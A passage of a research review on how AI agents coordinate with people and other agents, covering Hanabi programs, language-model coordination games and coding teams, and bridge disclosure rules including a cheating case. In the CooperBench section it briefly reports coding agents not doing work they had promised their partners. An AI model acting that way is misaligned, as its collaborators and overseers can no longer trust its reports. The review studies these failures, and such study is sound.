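| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both programs were better partners than the human experts for this mixed group. The evidence is only suggestive, because piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the human experts is about 1.4 times its standard error, treating the two averages as independent. The scores by skill level are more informative. The 42 participants who did not call themselves experts averaged 11.7 points with a human expert and about 16.5 with either program. Two experts playing together averaged 23.14, well above what experts scored with the programs.

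The experts probably relied on conventions that other experts knew and beginners did not. The programs had learned from Board Game Arena, where few of those experts play, so the programs' habits suited a broader group. The low scores of earlier agents are also less surprising given that even a very experienced person may average under 15 points with strangers.

In a second trial, experts played up to 20 games each for 60 cents a point, alternating between the two programs and knowing which one they had. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the ordinary best response. They scored a perfect 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response. If the programs were equally good, differences this large would appear by chance in roughly 10% of such trials for average scores and 6% for perfect games. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games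 to test the three stages separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

The experts scored higher with both programs than the participants in the single-game trial did. Practice with the same partner may have helped, but the experts were also a different group and had more reason to concentrate.

None of these trials compares the two routes directly. Hu and colleagues left out agents trained without human data, arguing that these agents scored only about 16 when paired with a model that imitates people, and that including them would be unfair. PiKL3 and the best-response agent scored around 23, but they had been trained to play with the imitation models they were paired with.

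### Similar scores, different opinions

In their 2021 trial, Siu and colleagues asked 29 adults what they thought of their partners. Each adult played a practice game, then three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. They answered questions after each game and compared the two partners at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the partners, though a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of a point or two. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt it understood them better and thought it was the better player. They were divided only on mental effort.

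The three people who reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Lower scores can't explain why these players disliked the Other-Play agent.

Participants complained about being ignored. One gave the Other-Play agent several hints and said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported little mental effort because they had stopped trying to work with the agent. A pair can still score well if the person learns to work around the agent, or if the agent makes good use of hints that the person gave for another reason, so the score doesn't show which player adapted.

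The ten less experienced participants rated the two partners about equally, while the 19 more experienced ones rated the Other-Play agent far lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognise familiar situations and expect certain responses, so their knowledge helps them much less when an agent responds differently. This fits the ratings and helps explain why Other-Play was not enough, since experienced people bring their own conventions.

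*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial than the 2021 one, in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents drawn at random from a set of eight. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, above the hand-written programs, so the 2021 result does not mean that people simply prefer hand-written programs to learned ones. The Other-Play agent again did poorly, as did one trained with Any-Play, although these two had the best average scores with a mixed group of other programs.

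In the larger trial, the correlation between the score and the ratings was 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Several properties of the agents that the researchers could measure without human players correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings. Among them were how strongly an agent's move was linked to its partner's next move (0.33) and how varied the agent's moves were (0.30). But these measures had only one value for each agent, and only seven agents remained in the comparison, so the figures could reflect almost any difference between the well-liked agents and the others.

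More direct evidence comes from a button participants could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent should have known from earlier information that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the agent should have known that the card was playable. Both kinds of mistake were rare when the agents played with one another, at around 1% or less for all but the random agent. People seem to notice a few obvious blunders and rate the agent lower for them.

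Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating would fall by nine points, about a quarter of the scale, if it discarded known playable cards one percentage point more often. That estimate goes beyond their data, because the seven agents' rates differed by only half a percentage point. Their practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, is to train agents to avoid moves that look like mistakes to a person, or to explain such moves beforehand.

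Neither of these trials included a human partner. Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) developed questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team, and tried them out in a small Hanabi study. Their preliminary results suggested that people saw hand-written and learned agents differently. A follow-up, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), has each participant play with a person, a hand-written agent called Piers and a Rainbow agent. The Rainbow agent learned by playing with Piers, whose rules came from human play, so its training may have taught it human habits. That makes it a better test of whether people object to learned agents as such. The follow-up had 409 participants across three studies, only one of which involved Hanabi.

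### What imitation costs

Learning from people requires a record of what they do. PiKL3 needed about 240,000 recorded games, and generating its own training games from them took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. Lockhart and colleagues used a million deals, which they could get only because a program already bid in a human style. Few kinds of teamwork outside popular online games leave this many records, and the challenge results show how much worse an agent can do with less data.

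An agent that learns from one community's play learns that community's conventions. Lockhart and colleagues state that their method needs data in which everyone uses the same conventions, and warn that it may not serve minority groups whose conventions appear in no large dataset. Hu and colleagues trained on a mixed population, and their agents worked best with non-experts. The challenge's games come from hanab.live and follow H-Group's conventions, so a high ranking there is weak evidence of how well an agent would play with a beginner on Board Game Arena.

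A model trained to imitate people can copy their mistakes along with their conventions. Hu and colleagues note that such models often play worse than the average person they learned from, because they cannot look ahead as people do. Search can correct many of these errors, as the bridge results show, but it relies on the model's imperfect predictions of what the partner will do. Even at 93.9% accuracy, a network would predict three calls in a row correctly only about 83% of the time if its errors were independent.

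Search with a fixed partner also can't correct a weakness in the conventions themselves, because a better meaning for a bid helps only if both partners adopt it. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that people could learn from an agent's improvements. But their compatible agent can't propose a new convention, so it can only teach better judgement within the existing system.

Hu and colleagues propose adapting the human model to each person over repeated games, which could help when a partner's habits differ from the average. Designers could also describe the desired conventions in words. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to train Hanabi agents to follow either of two strategies common among people. Human partners coordinated much better with these agents when they knew the instructions.

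## Do language models coordinate better because they can reason and talk?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including Hanabi guides and arguments about what a hint means. They can also reason in words about a partner before choosing a move. Both help, but in 2026 leading models still chose arbitrary codes and lost points when their partners chose different ones. Letting agents talk solves some of these problems if they have time to reply and notice what they need to agree on.

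### Hanabi with three kinds of prompt

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in teams of two to five, with the same model in every seat. Each model played ten games at each team size. The simplest of three prompts, called Watson, lists the cards the player can see, the discards, the tokens, and what hints have directly revealed. Sherlock adds strategy advice, an instruction to calculate probabilities, and the game software's list of what each hidden card could still be. Mycroft removes that list and requires the model to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

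With Sherlock, the best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. Ramesh and colleagues say experienced people score about 18 to 23 and the best specialised programs score above 23. They let teams that lost all three lives keep their points, so the models would have scored lower under the published rules.

The extra help in Sherlock raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points over Watson and o4-mini gained only 0.6, while nearly all the models that don't reason at length before answering got worse. Keeping their own notes also lowered the four strongest models' scores. Compared with Sherlock, o3 lost about 1.2 points, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. Models given identical prompts also played differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then turned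 cautious, sometimes too late, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives.

Much of this seems to come from a lack of skill rather than from clashing conventions. Two agents trained with level 1 off-belief learning average nearly 21 points while reading hints almost literally, so a pair that averages 18 is not yet using all the literal information it has.

That may also explain why mixed teams did fairly well. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-mini players, the average score was between the 11.3 points of an all-o4-mini team and the 14.9 of an all-Grok-3-mini team. By contrast, the learned agents in the partner-swap test did far worse with each other than with copies of themselves. But Ramesh and colleagues mixed only two models, and players who rely little on conventions have few to disagree about. The study's scoring rule also softens the penalty for the worst failures.

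Skill can improve quickly. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model with four billion parameters on o3's ratings of possible moves, and its average score with the Sherlock prompt rose by 7.5 points, to within about three points of o4-mini. In a test on The Crew, another cooperative card game, GPT-5 lost only 8 of 100 games. *GPT-5 can beat some of the harder missions* attributes five of those losses to poor planning and two to miscounting cards.

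### Knowing a convention and sharing it

Dizdarević and colleagues paired DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, with their human proxies, which already had conventions. In two-player games the pair averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt also described H-Group's conventions. The median was zero in both cases, so the pair lost all its lives in at least half the games. With the conventions in the prompt, the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more.

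Reading the conventions therefore helped a great deal, but the model still ruined many games that might otherwise have gone well. Off-belief learning, which had no description of human conventions, averaged 21.04 with the same proxies. In three-player games DeepSeek-R1 did better, and the description hardly mattered, with averages of 14.38 without it and 14.62 with it. DeepSeek-R1's averages are less precise than the other agents' because Dizdarević and colleagues could run only 100 games with it instead of 1,000.

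Hayler and colleagues tested newer models on a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. The models scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points achieved by agents trained with a high entropy bonus. In a common failure, the player receiving a hint relied on the good-touch principle and assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving the hint had not followed that principle. The principle was presumably in both models' training data. A convention that only one partner applies can do more harm than having no convention, because it makes that partner confident in a wrong interpretation of the hint.

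### Nine small games

Hanabi requires memory and planning as well as signalling, so a low score doesn't show which of these failed. Hayler and colleagues therefore built a set of nine small games, each meant to isolate one difficulty in coordinating. Besides Cat and Dog and the two versions of Tiny Hanabi, the set includes a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it, a tunnel with a gap that only one player can pass through at a time, and levers whose numbers are shuffled separately for each player.

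The researchers tested language models in two forms. A text agent reads the rules and chooses each move during the game. A code agent writes a program for each role before the game starts, and the researchers pair its program for one role with another agent's program for the other. In the prompts, they told every agent that it would play with independently made partners and should aim to score well with them.

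GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games as text agents, each paired with a copy of itself. A game counted as a failure if it ended at or below a set score, such as zero in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues considered both models' failure rates high in every game except the tunnel and the shuffled levers. The rates in those seven games ranged from 4% to 53%. Hayler and colleagues argue that failure rates should be close to zero in games this simple, though some of these rates would be respectable in a harder task.

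### Two "natural" codes

In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better and that removing the barrier would guarantee 5 points. It then chose "on means cat", reasoning that switching something on usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is a kind of warning, so "on" naturally means "dog". Either argument might seem persuasive on its own.

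Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times to see what it usually does. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal by removing the barrier about 75% of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it almost every time, and when they played Bob and saw only a light, they declined to guess.

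The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. Sending a signal could now make sense, because a model with a consistent idea of the natural code could expect its copy to share it. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, as though it expected its copy to understand its signal. But it nearly always turned the light on, for cats and dogs alike, so even a copy that reasoned perfectly could not have worked out the animal.

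More reasoning had mixed effects. The table shows how often three later models removed the barrier when allowed different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 improved a lot, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 mini, extra reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often concluded without good reason that its partner shared its code. Reasoning at greater length doesn't help a model pick the same code as its partner if the partner can argue at equal length for the other code.

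The models' choices also changed when the wording changed but the payoffs did not. The GPT models removed the barrier more often when the signal was described as a red or blue light instead of a light that was on or off. When Hayler and colleagues translated the rules into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

Code agents had similar trouble. In Cat and Dog, their programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when different models wrote the programs for the two roles. Many programs ordered the animals and the light settings, then matched the first animal with the first setting, but they used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order would also fail between an English program and a German one, since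 *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### Where words help

Players who have never practised together can still use labels to coordinate. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes, a player who avoids signalling can secure 8 points. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because most of them independently chose the alphabetical code. Methods such as Other-Play ignore labels, so they would score only 8.

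In the original version, the only joint policy that earns 10 points happens to go against alphabetical order. Programs by different models averaged only 6.48 points because some followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. Hayler and colleagues found the same conflict in a lever game where one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro always chose the one that paid more.

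Text agents did best at hint-guess, the game in which off-belief learning is too cautious. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and has to identify it by showing a card from their own hand. Suppose the partner holds A1 and B2, and the player holds A1 and C3. If the target is A1, the player shows A1. If it is B2, the player can show C3, even though the two cards have nothing in common, because the partner can infer that a player who meant A1 would have shown A1. Grice described this kind of inference. Four models gave the hint a person would give in every game that required only this inference, and in 94% of games that also required matching similar cards.

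Explicit reasoning also helps when players can improve only by changing their strategies together. In another small game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. She should jump only if it is the trampoline, and he should pull the lever only if she jumps. Neither player gains by following this plan alone, so standard learning algorithms usually settle on never jumping and never pulling. Several language models worked out the better plan directly from the rules.

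### Principles for meeting a stranger

Developers of learning agents can agree on a training method without agreeing on a code. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models, a short text of general principles that independent developers would all add to their agents' prompts. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

The handwritten version of the principles tells an agent to avoid any move that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent must check whether a different signalling code would work equally well, and whether the two players could just as easily swap roles. If either is true, it should choose another move. The table shows how often games between two copies of the same model failed, with and without these principles.

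| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: without | Grok 4.1 Fast: with | GPT-5.2: without | GPT-5.2: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ten-round signalling, signals shuffled | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best policy | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two best policies | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Fragile bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
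| Narrow tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Choosing a matching row and column | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Shuffled levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The principles also worked between different models in Cat and Dog. In a test of four models, every pairing scored 5 in all five of its games. Giving the models worked examples of good coordination from other games was much less reliable, and some pairings still averaged −1.

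But the same caution lowers scores when players have time to build a convention. In the ten-round signalling game, always revealing the answer earns 50 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 82.7, and both had used the early rounds to find out what the signals meant. With the principles in their prompts, both revealed the answer every time and so averaged 50.

When Grok played on the fragile bridge without the principles, the bridge sometimes collapsed, losing 1,000 points. With the principles it never collapsed, but the players more often got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. For code agents, the principles made little difference in most games and did some harm in Tiny Hanabi with two best policies, where the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. The programs could no longer use the alphabetical code that had been working.

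Hayler and colleagues think too much caution is better than relying on a code the partner may not share. That is sensible when a failure would be catastrophic, as on the bridge, but harder to defend in the ten-round game, where Grok gave up nearly half its points to avoid failures that had occurred in 4% of games.

They also had a language model improve the principles by repeatedly editing the text, testing each edit in Cat and Dog and on the bridge, and keeping those that did well. The revised principles advise agents to prefer moves that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This is less strict than avoiding every arbitrary convention, and it gave Grok 4.1 Fast better scores overall as a text agent. But neither version improved the models' scores in the small Hanabi.

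### Why not just talk?

All these games restrict communication, so one could object that bridge and Hanabi are hard only because their rules forbid the messages that real agents can send each other. If messages were allowed, Alice could tell Bob "it's a cat", or the two could agree on a code before starting, and nobody would need Other-Play or a list of principles.

The objection is right about many cases, and *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) shows that talking can help. It uses the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A diner needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, all the forks are taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

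When five copies of a language model acted simultaneously without talking, the share of games that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players who moved at random deadlocked in only 13% of games. Identical agents in identical positions tend to reason their way to the same move, but these games required them to make different moves.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let the Gemini agents send messages before each move. One round of messages barely helped, and 87% of games still ended in deadlock. With three rounds, none of 20 games ended that way. In a single round, the agents all announce their plans at once and can't discuss a clash. Further rounds let them revise those plans until the plans fit together.

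A rule in the prompt prevented deadlock as well as three rounds of talk did. Even-numbered diners were instructed to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left, and again none of 20 games ended in deadlock. The opposite rule would have worked equally well, so this is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it required no messages during the game. The communication test covered only one model, so other models might need more or fewer rounds.

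### Talking about different mazes

Messages need interpreting too. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same maze, with about half the squares hidden from each. The agents could say anything in any format, but had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both partial maps. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone, although the two copies together had the same information as the single agent.

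Two copies of Grok-3 had a typical misunderstanding about a maze. One described squares by row and then column, without saying so, and the other read the numbers as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both systems, so it was not immediately obvious that the agents were picturing different mazes.

The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by stating its coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but proposed no common way to describe positions. When the two worked together, they completed 77% of the shortest route on average if o3 spoke first, and 62% if GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

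Davidson and colleagues also let o3 write only the opening message, then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. The two weak models did much better than a weak pair that started without o3's message. Since o3 had seen only half the maze, it could not have supplied the whole route, so most of the benefit probably came from the shared coordinates. Bringing o3 in later, after the conversation had become confused, helped less. People usually start conversations with AI systems, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that a vague first request may also make collaboration worse, though they tested no human partners.

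### Saying how sure you are

Agents can also lose information by exchanging conclusions without the uncertainty behind them. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, illustrate this with a puzzle whose answer is yes or no. In a three-clue version, the probability of yes is

0.5 ± 0.20 ± 0.15 ± 0.10.

Alice knows the sign of the 0.20. The sign of the 0.15 also depends on a clue that only Bob has, and the sign of the 0.10 depends on both of those clues and another of Alice's.

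Suppose the 0.20 is positive, so Alice says "yes". Bob can now work out that the 0.15 is negative. His estimate is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55, so he says "yes" too. He would also have said "yes" at 0.85, so Alice can't tell which estimate he reached. If the 0.10 is negative as well, the true probability is 0.45 and the best answer is "no", but neither player finds out. This kind of error happens a quarter of the time. If Bob had said "0.55", Alice could have worked out his clue and corrected the answer.

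The remedy depends on the numbers being calibrated, so that an agent that states 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that language models in the maze task often did no better when they stated probabilities than when they only proposed moves. Performance improved consistently once the researchers corrected the probabilities using a record of how often such statements had been right. In effect, the correction is a partner model, since a listener needs to know what "70%" means from a particular speaker, just as a Hanabi player needs to know what "red" means from a particular partner.

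### Coding partners who talk past each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination on less artificial work by giving two coding agents related features to add to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other freely, and the researchers then merged and tested their code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks as pairs, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features.

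A single agent has an advantage here because it sees both sets of instructions, so comparing pairs that could send messages with pairs that could not is a better test of whether talking helps. Talking significantly reduced the number of conflicting edits for most of the models, but it made no significant difference to the success rate, even though some agents spent up to 20% of their steps talking. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case they divided the lines successfully but never mentioned the values their two features had to share.

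Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because the two were working in separate copies. Only 26% failed because of poor communication, such as an unanswered question. Pairs did better when they were specific early on. Edits conflicted in 29% of attempts in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 52% of the others.

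Agents can even discuss the right issue without settling it. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an eight-step program for calculating invoices, in which two of the steps had to round numbers the same way. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten, although they discussed rounding every time. No agent in the teams of eight was responsible for making the two steps match, whereas in the smaller teams one agent handled both steps and made them consistent.

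Messages also take up time and computing power. In one run that *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) examined, 45% of replies achieved nothing, such as idle agents reporting that they were idle or congratulating another agent. In another run, three agents claimed the same task in the first round and each did it differently. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that stronger models wrote more to each other, but that more communication did not produce better results. Most of those messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the finished work anyway, so the finding is weak evidence about teams that have something to negotiate.

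### Meeting at a narrow gap

Some encounters leave little time for discussion. Hayler and colleagues based their tunnel game on a video of two Waymo robotaxis that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works well with human drivers, who usually go when given the chance, but two cars with the same cautious policy can keep waiting for each other.

In the game, text agents paired with their own copies nearly always succeeded. Programs written by different models failed about 17% of the time when paired with each other. Programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote separately failed in two of three pairings, although each worked perfectly when it controlled both players. A company could therefore test its program against itself, see no failures, and still have trouble when the program is paired with another version.

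A message such as "you go first" would solve this if both vehicles could receive it, understood it the same way and didn't send it at the same moment. If they do send it together, they need another round of messages, and by then they may have reached the gap. A rule agreed in advance, such as "the vehicle closer to the gap goes first", avoids the delay as long as both measure the distance the same way and each knows that the other follows the rule.

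## Can agents' conventions be disclosed, as bridge requires?

Bridge partners may give their bids almost any meaning, but they must tell their opponents what it is. A bidding program could in principle follow this rule, because its designers can check which hands lead it to make each bid and describe them. However, researchers have mostly left the rule out of their tests. A description short enough for a person to use also omits some of the information the program's partner gets from the bid.

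### What players have to reveal

The World Bridge Federation (WBF) publishes the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, the rules of tournament play. It invited suggestions for a new edition in *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (WBF, 2022), but its website still listed the 2017 Laws in June 2026. *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (WBF, 2023) announced revisions to Law 73, on communication, and Law 89, on misconduct, effective 1 January 2024.

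The duty to disclose comes from Law 40, which the Polish bridge union (PZBS) reproduces in *Partnership Understandings*. Each pair must make its agreements available to its opponents, including any the partners never discussed but picked up by playing together. Pairs usually list their main agreements on a convention card, which opponents may read when it is their turn. Players may not look at their own card during the auction, because they have to remember their system. Organisers can also require alerts, which warn opponents that a call has a meaning they may not expect.

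Opponents can also ask about a call, and the bidder's partner answers. In the sample auction, North would explain that South's 2♣ asked for a four-card major and promised nothing in clubs. The partner must disclose everything they know from agreement or experience with the bidder, but not what any bridge player could work out. Ireland's bridge association, CBAI (2024), adds that opponents are entitled to know if a call rules out certain hands because the pair would bid them another way. If a poor explanation harms the opponents, the tournament director can adjust the score.

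Players don't have to reveal their cards or promise to follow their system. A player may bluff by making a bid that misdescribes the hand, as long as the partner has no more reason to expect it than the opponents do. If the player bluffs often, the partner will learn to expect it, and the habit becomes an agreement that the pair must disclose.

Some systems are so unusual that opponents would struggle to prepare for them even with a full description. The WBF (2023) systems policy, which a 2024 policy has replaced, therefore allowed "highly unusual" systems only in the knockout stages of the main world team championships. This category included any system in which a player could open the bidding at the one level with 7 points or fewer. Pairs using these systems had to submit them in full in advance, and their opponents could bring a written defence of up to 50 words.

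### Secret keys and hesitations

During the play, defenders also signal to each other through the cards they choose. The meaning of these signals can stay secret even if the defenders explain the rule behind them, because the rule can depend on something only they know. Suppose the declarer's bidding has shown exactly five spades, and the dummy has three. The defenders hold the other five. Each defender can subtract their own spades from five to find out how many their partner has, so both know which of them has more, but the declarer does not.

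The defenders could agree that a high card asks the partner to lead the suit again if the defender on the declarer's left has more spades than the other defender, and that otherwise a low card asks for this. The declarer could know this rule and still be unable to read the signal. Bridge players call such signals encrypted, because reading them requires a key that only the defenders have. Both the WBF and the European Bridge League's *EBL Systems Policy* ban them.

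Partners must also communicate only through the calls and cards themselves. *Law 73* (2024) forbids them to send messages through emphasis, mannerisms or deliberate hesitation. An unintentional pause is not an offence, but the player's partner must avoid taking advantage of anything it reveals. The opponents may draw conclusions from the pause at their own risk.

### A code in the angle of a card

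In 2015 investigators examined accusations that several leading pairs had exchanged secret signals. One of the pairs was Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, who played for Monaco at the 2014 European championships. They denied the accusation. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) sets out the evidence in detail.

Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of six of the pair's 13 matches. She noticed that when they led the first card of the play, they sometimes placed it vertically on the table and sometimes horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the player still held the ace, king or queen of that suit. That would help the partner decide whether to lead the suit again.

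Nicolas Hammond, a statistical expert for the European Bridge League, counted 112 leads from all 13 matches:

| Leader's remaining cards in the suit | Placed vertically | Placed horizontally |
|---|---|---|
| Include an ace, king or queen | 42 | 3 |
| Do not include one | 5 | 62 |

If the angle had nothing to do with the cards, about 19 of the 47 vertical leads should have come from a suit with a remaining high card. To work out the chance of seeing exactly 42, Hammond compared the leads to coloured balls drawn from an urn:

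C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) / C(112, 47) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The counts also show what an informed partner could have learned. Before looking at the angle, the chance of a remaining high card was 45/112, or 40%. After a vertical card it was 89%, and after a horizontal one 5%.

Greg Lawler, another of the league's experts, calculated that even if people had considered a million possible codes, the chance that any would fit so well by accident was less than one in 100 million. An expert for the players later objected that a pattern found in a set of data will always fit that data. He illustrated this with a more complicated code that the defence had fitted to the same leads.

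The seven matches Mevius had not used provide a better test, and the league counted 59 usable leads in them. All 27 vertical cards came from suits with a remaining high card, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. If the angles were random, the chance of a perfect split like this would be 1/C(59, 27), or about one in 5 × 10¹⁶.

Another defence expert pointed out that these figures are the chance of seeing the pattern if the angles were random, not the chance that the players were innocent. To judge their innocence, a tribunal must also consider other explanations, such as an unconscious habit. The league argued that the players had offered no alternative explanation.

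### How the appeal treated the statistics

The league banned the players for five years individually and for life as a pair. In January 2018 a three-member panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the decision by majority. The league had to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Because the charge was serious, the panel needed a high level of certainty.

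The majority thought the alleged code had too many inconsistencies. At least 15 cards lay at an angle that could count as diagonal, and eight of the 112 leads didn't fit the code. On some hands the information would have been useless, and on others the players seemed to have acted against it. The league's own experts acknowledged they might have found only part of a code.

Several of these objections are about how well the code would have worked, not whether the angle was related to the cards. A partner can still learn a great deal from a signal that is occasionally wrong, as the change from 40% to 89% shows. The majority also objected that one of Hammond's later calculations left out 35 diagonal or ambiguous cards. That criticism is fair, but his first calculation did include diagonal cards, each assigned to the closer direction. He judged the angles by eye, which could have introduced bias,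 though the league reported that a defence expert's computer measurements led to disagreement about only one card.

But a correlation doesn't prove that two people made an agreement, and the law then in force described the offence as exchanging information through "prearranged methods". The European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018) quotes the panel's statement that its ruling did not mean the players were innocent.

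The league decided not to appeal, the bridge news site Neapolitan Club (2018) reported, but it continued to exclude the pair from its events, according to IMP's *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018). An Italian appeal body later cancelled a separate three-year suspension, Neapolitan Club reported. In other cases, according to the league's submissions to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a German pair had admitted wrongdoing and an Israeli pair had not appealed against its ban.

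The wording that took effect in 2024 gives statistics a larger role. It no longer mentions prearranged methods, and under it even attempting to send a partner information by prohibited means is an offence. Under Law 89, which appears alongside *Law 73*, statistical analysis can establish a charge. A significant correlation between a player's manner and cards can be grounds for a finding, regardless of how the deal turned out or what the partner did next. A panel using this wording would have less reason to ask whether the code helped on every hand.

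An investigator would still need to guard against coincidence, because anyone who checks 20 unrelated mannerisms at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look significant by chance. Testing a suspected code on new deals is therefore as important under the new wording as under the old.

### Working out what a learned bid means

Lockhart and colleagues set bridge's disclosure rules aside. The version of their bidder that partnered WBridge5 still had a partial substitute for disclosure, because it had to stay close to Standard American, a published system that meets the rules. A program that invents its own system has no published description, so somebody has to work out what its bids mean from its behaviour.

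To work out what a program's call means, a designer can deal many random hands, let the program bid them, and collect the hands on which it makes a given call after a given auction. The full meaning of the call is the probability of each hand in that collection. A summary might give the range of points and the number of cards in each suit.

A miniature bidding game used by Tian and colleagues shows what a summary can lose. The game has only hearts and spades, and each partner holds between zero and four hearts. In one policy their program learned, the first player opens 1♠ with no hearts, and the partner replies as follows:

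| Partner's hearts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to 1♠ | 2♠ | 2♠ | 2♥ | Pass | 2♥ |

A description of 2♥ based only on the range of hands would be "two to four hearts", but the program never bids 2♥ with three. A copy of the program can rely on this, while an opponent who knows only the range will allow for a three-heart hand that the bidder cannot have. The Irish rule about excluded hands would require the pair to say "two or four hearts, but not three". The pass also needs an explanation, because it shows exactly three hearts and many people would take it to mean that the partner has nothing to add.

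In this game a precise description takes only a few extra words. In full bridge a player can hold any of about 635 billion hands, and a complete list of exceptions could be very long. Tian and colleagues summarised in a table the opening calls of their full-bridge bidder, which opened 1♥ with 4 to 16 points and four to six hearts, and 2♥ with 8 to 15 points and at least five hearts. A hand with 10 points and five hearts fits both descriptions, so an opponent couldn't tell from the table which bid the program would choose.

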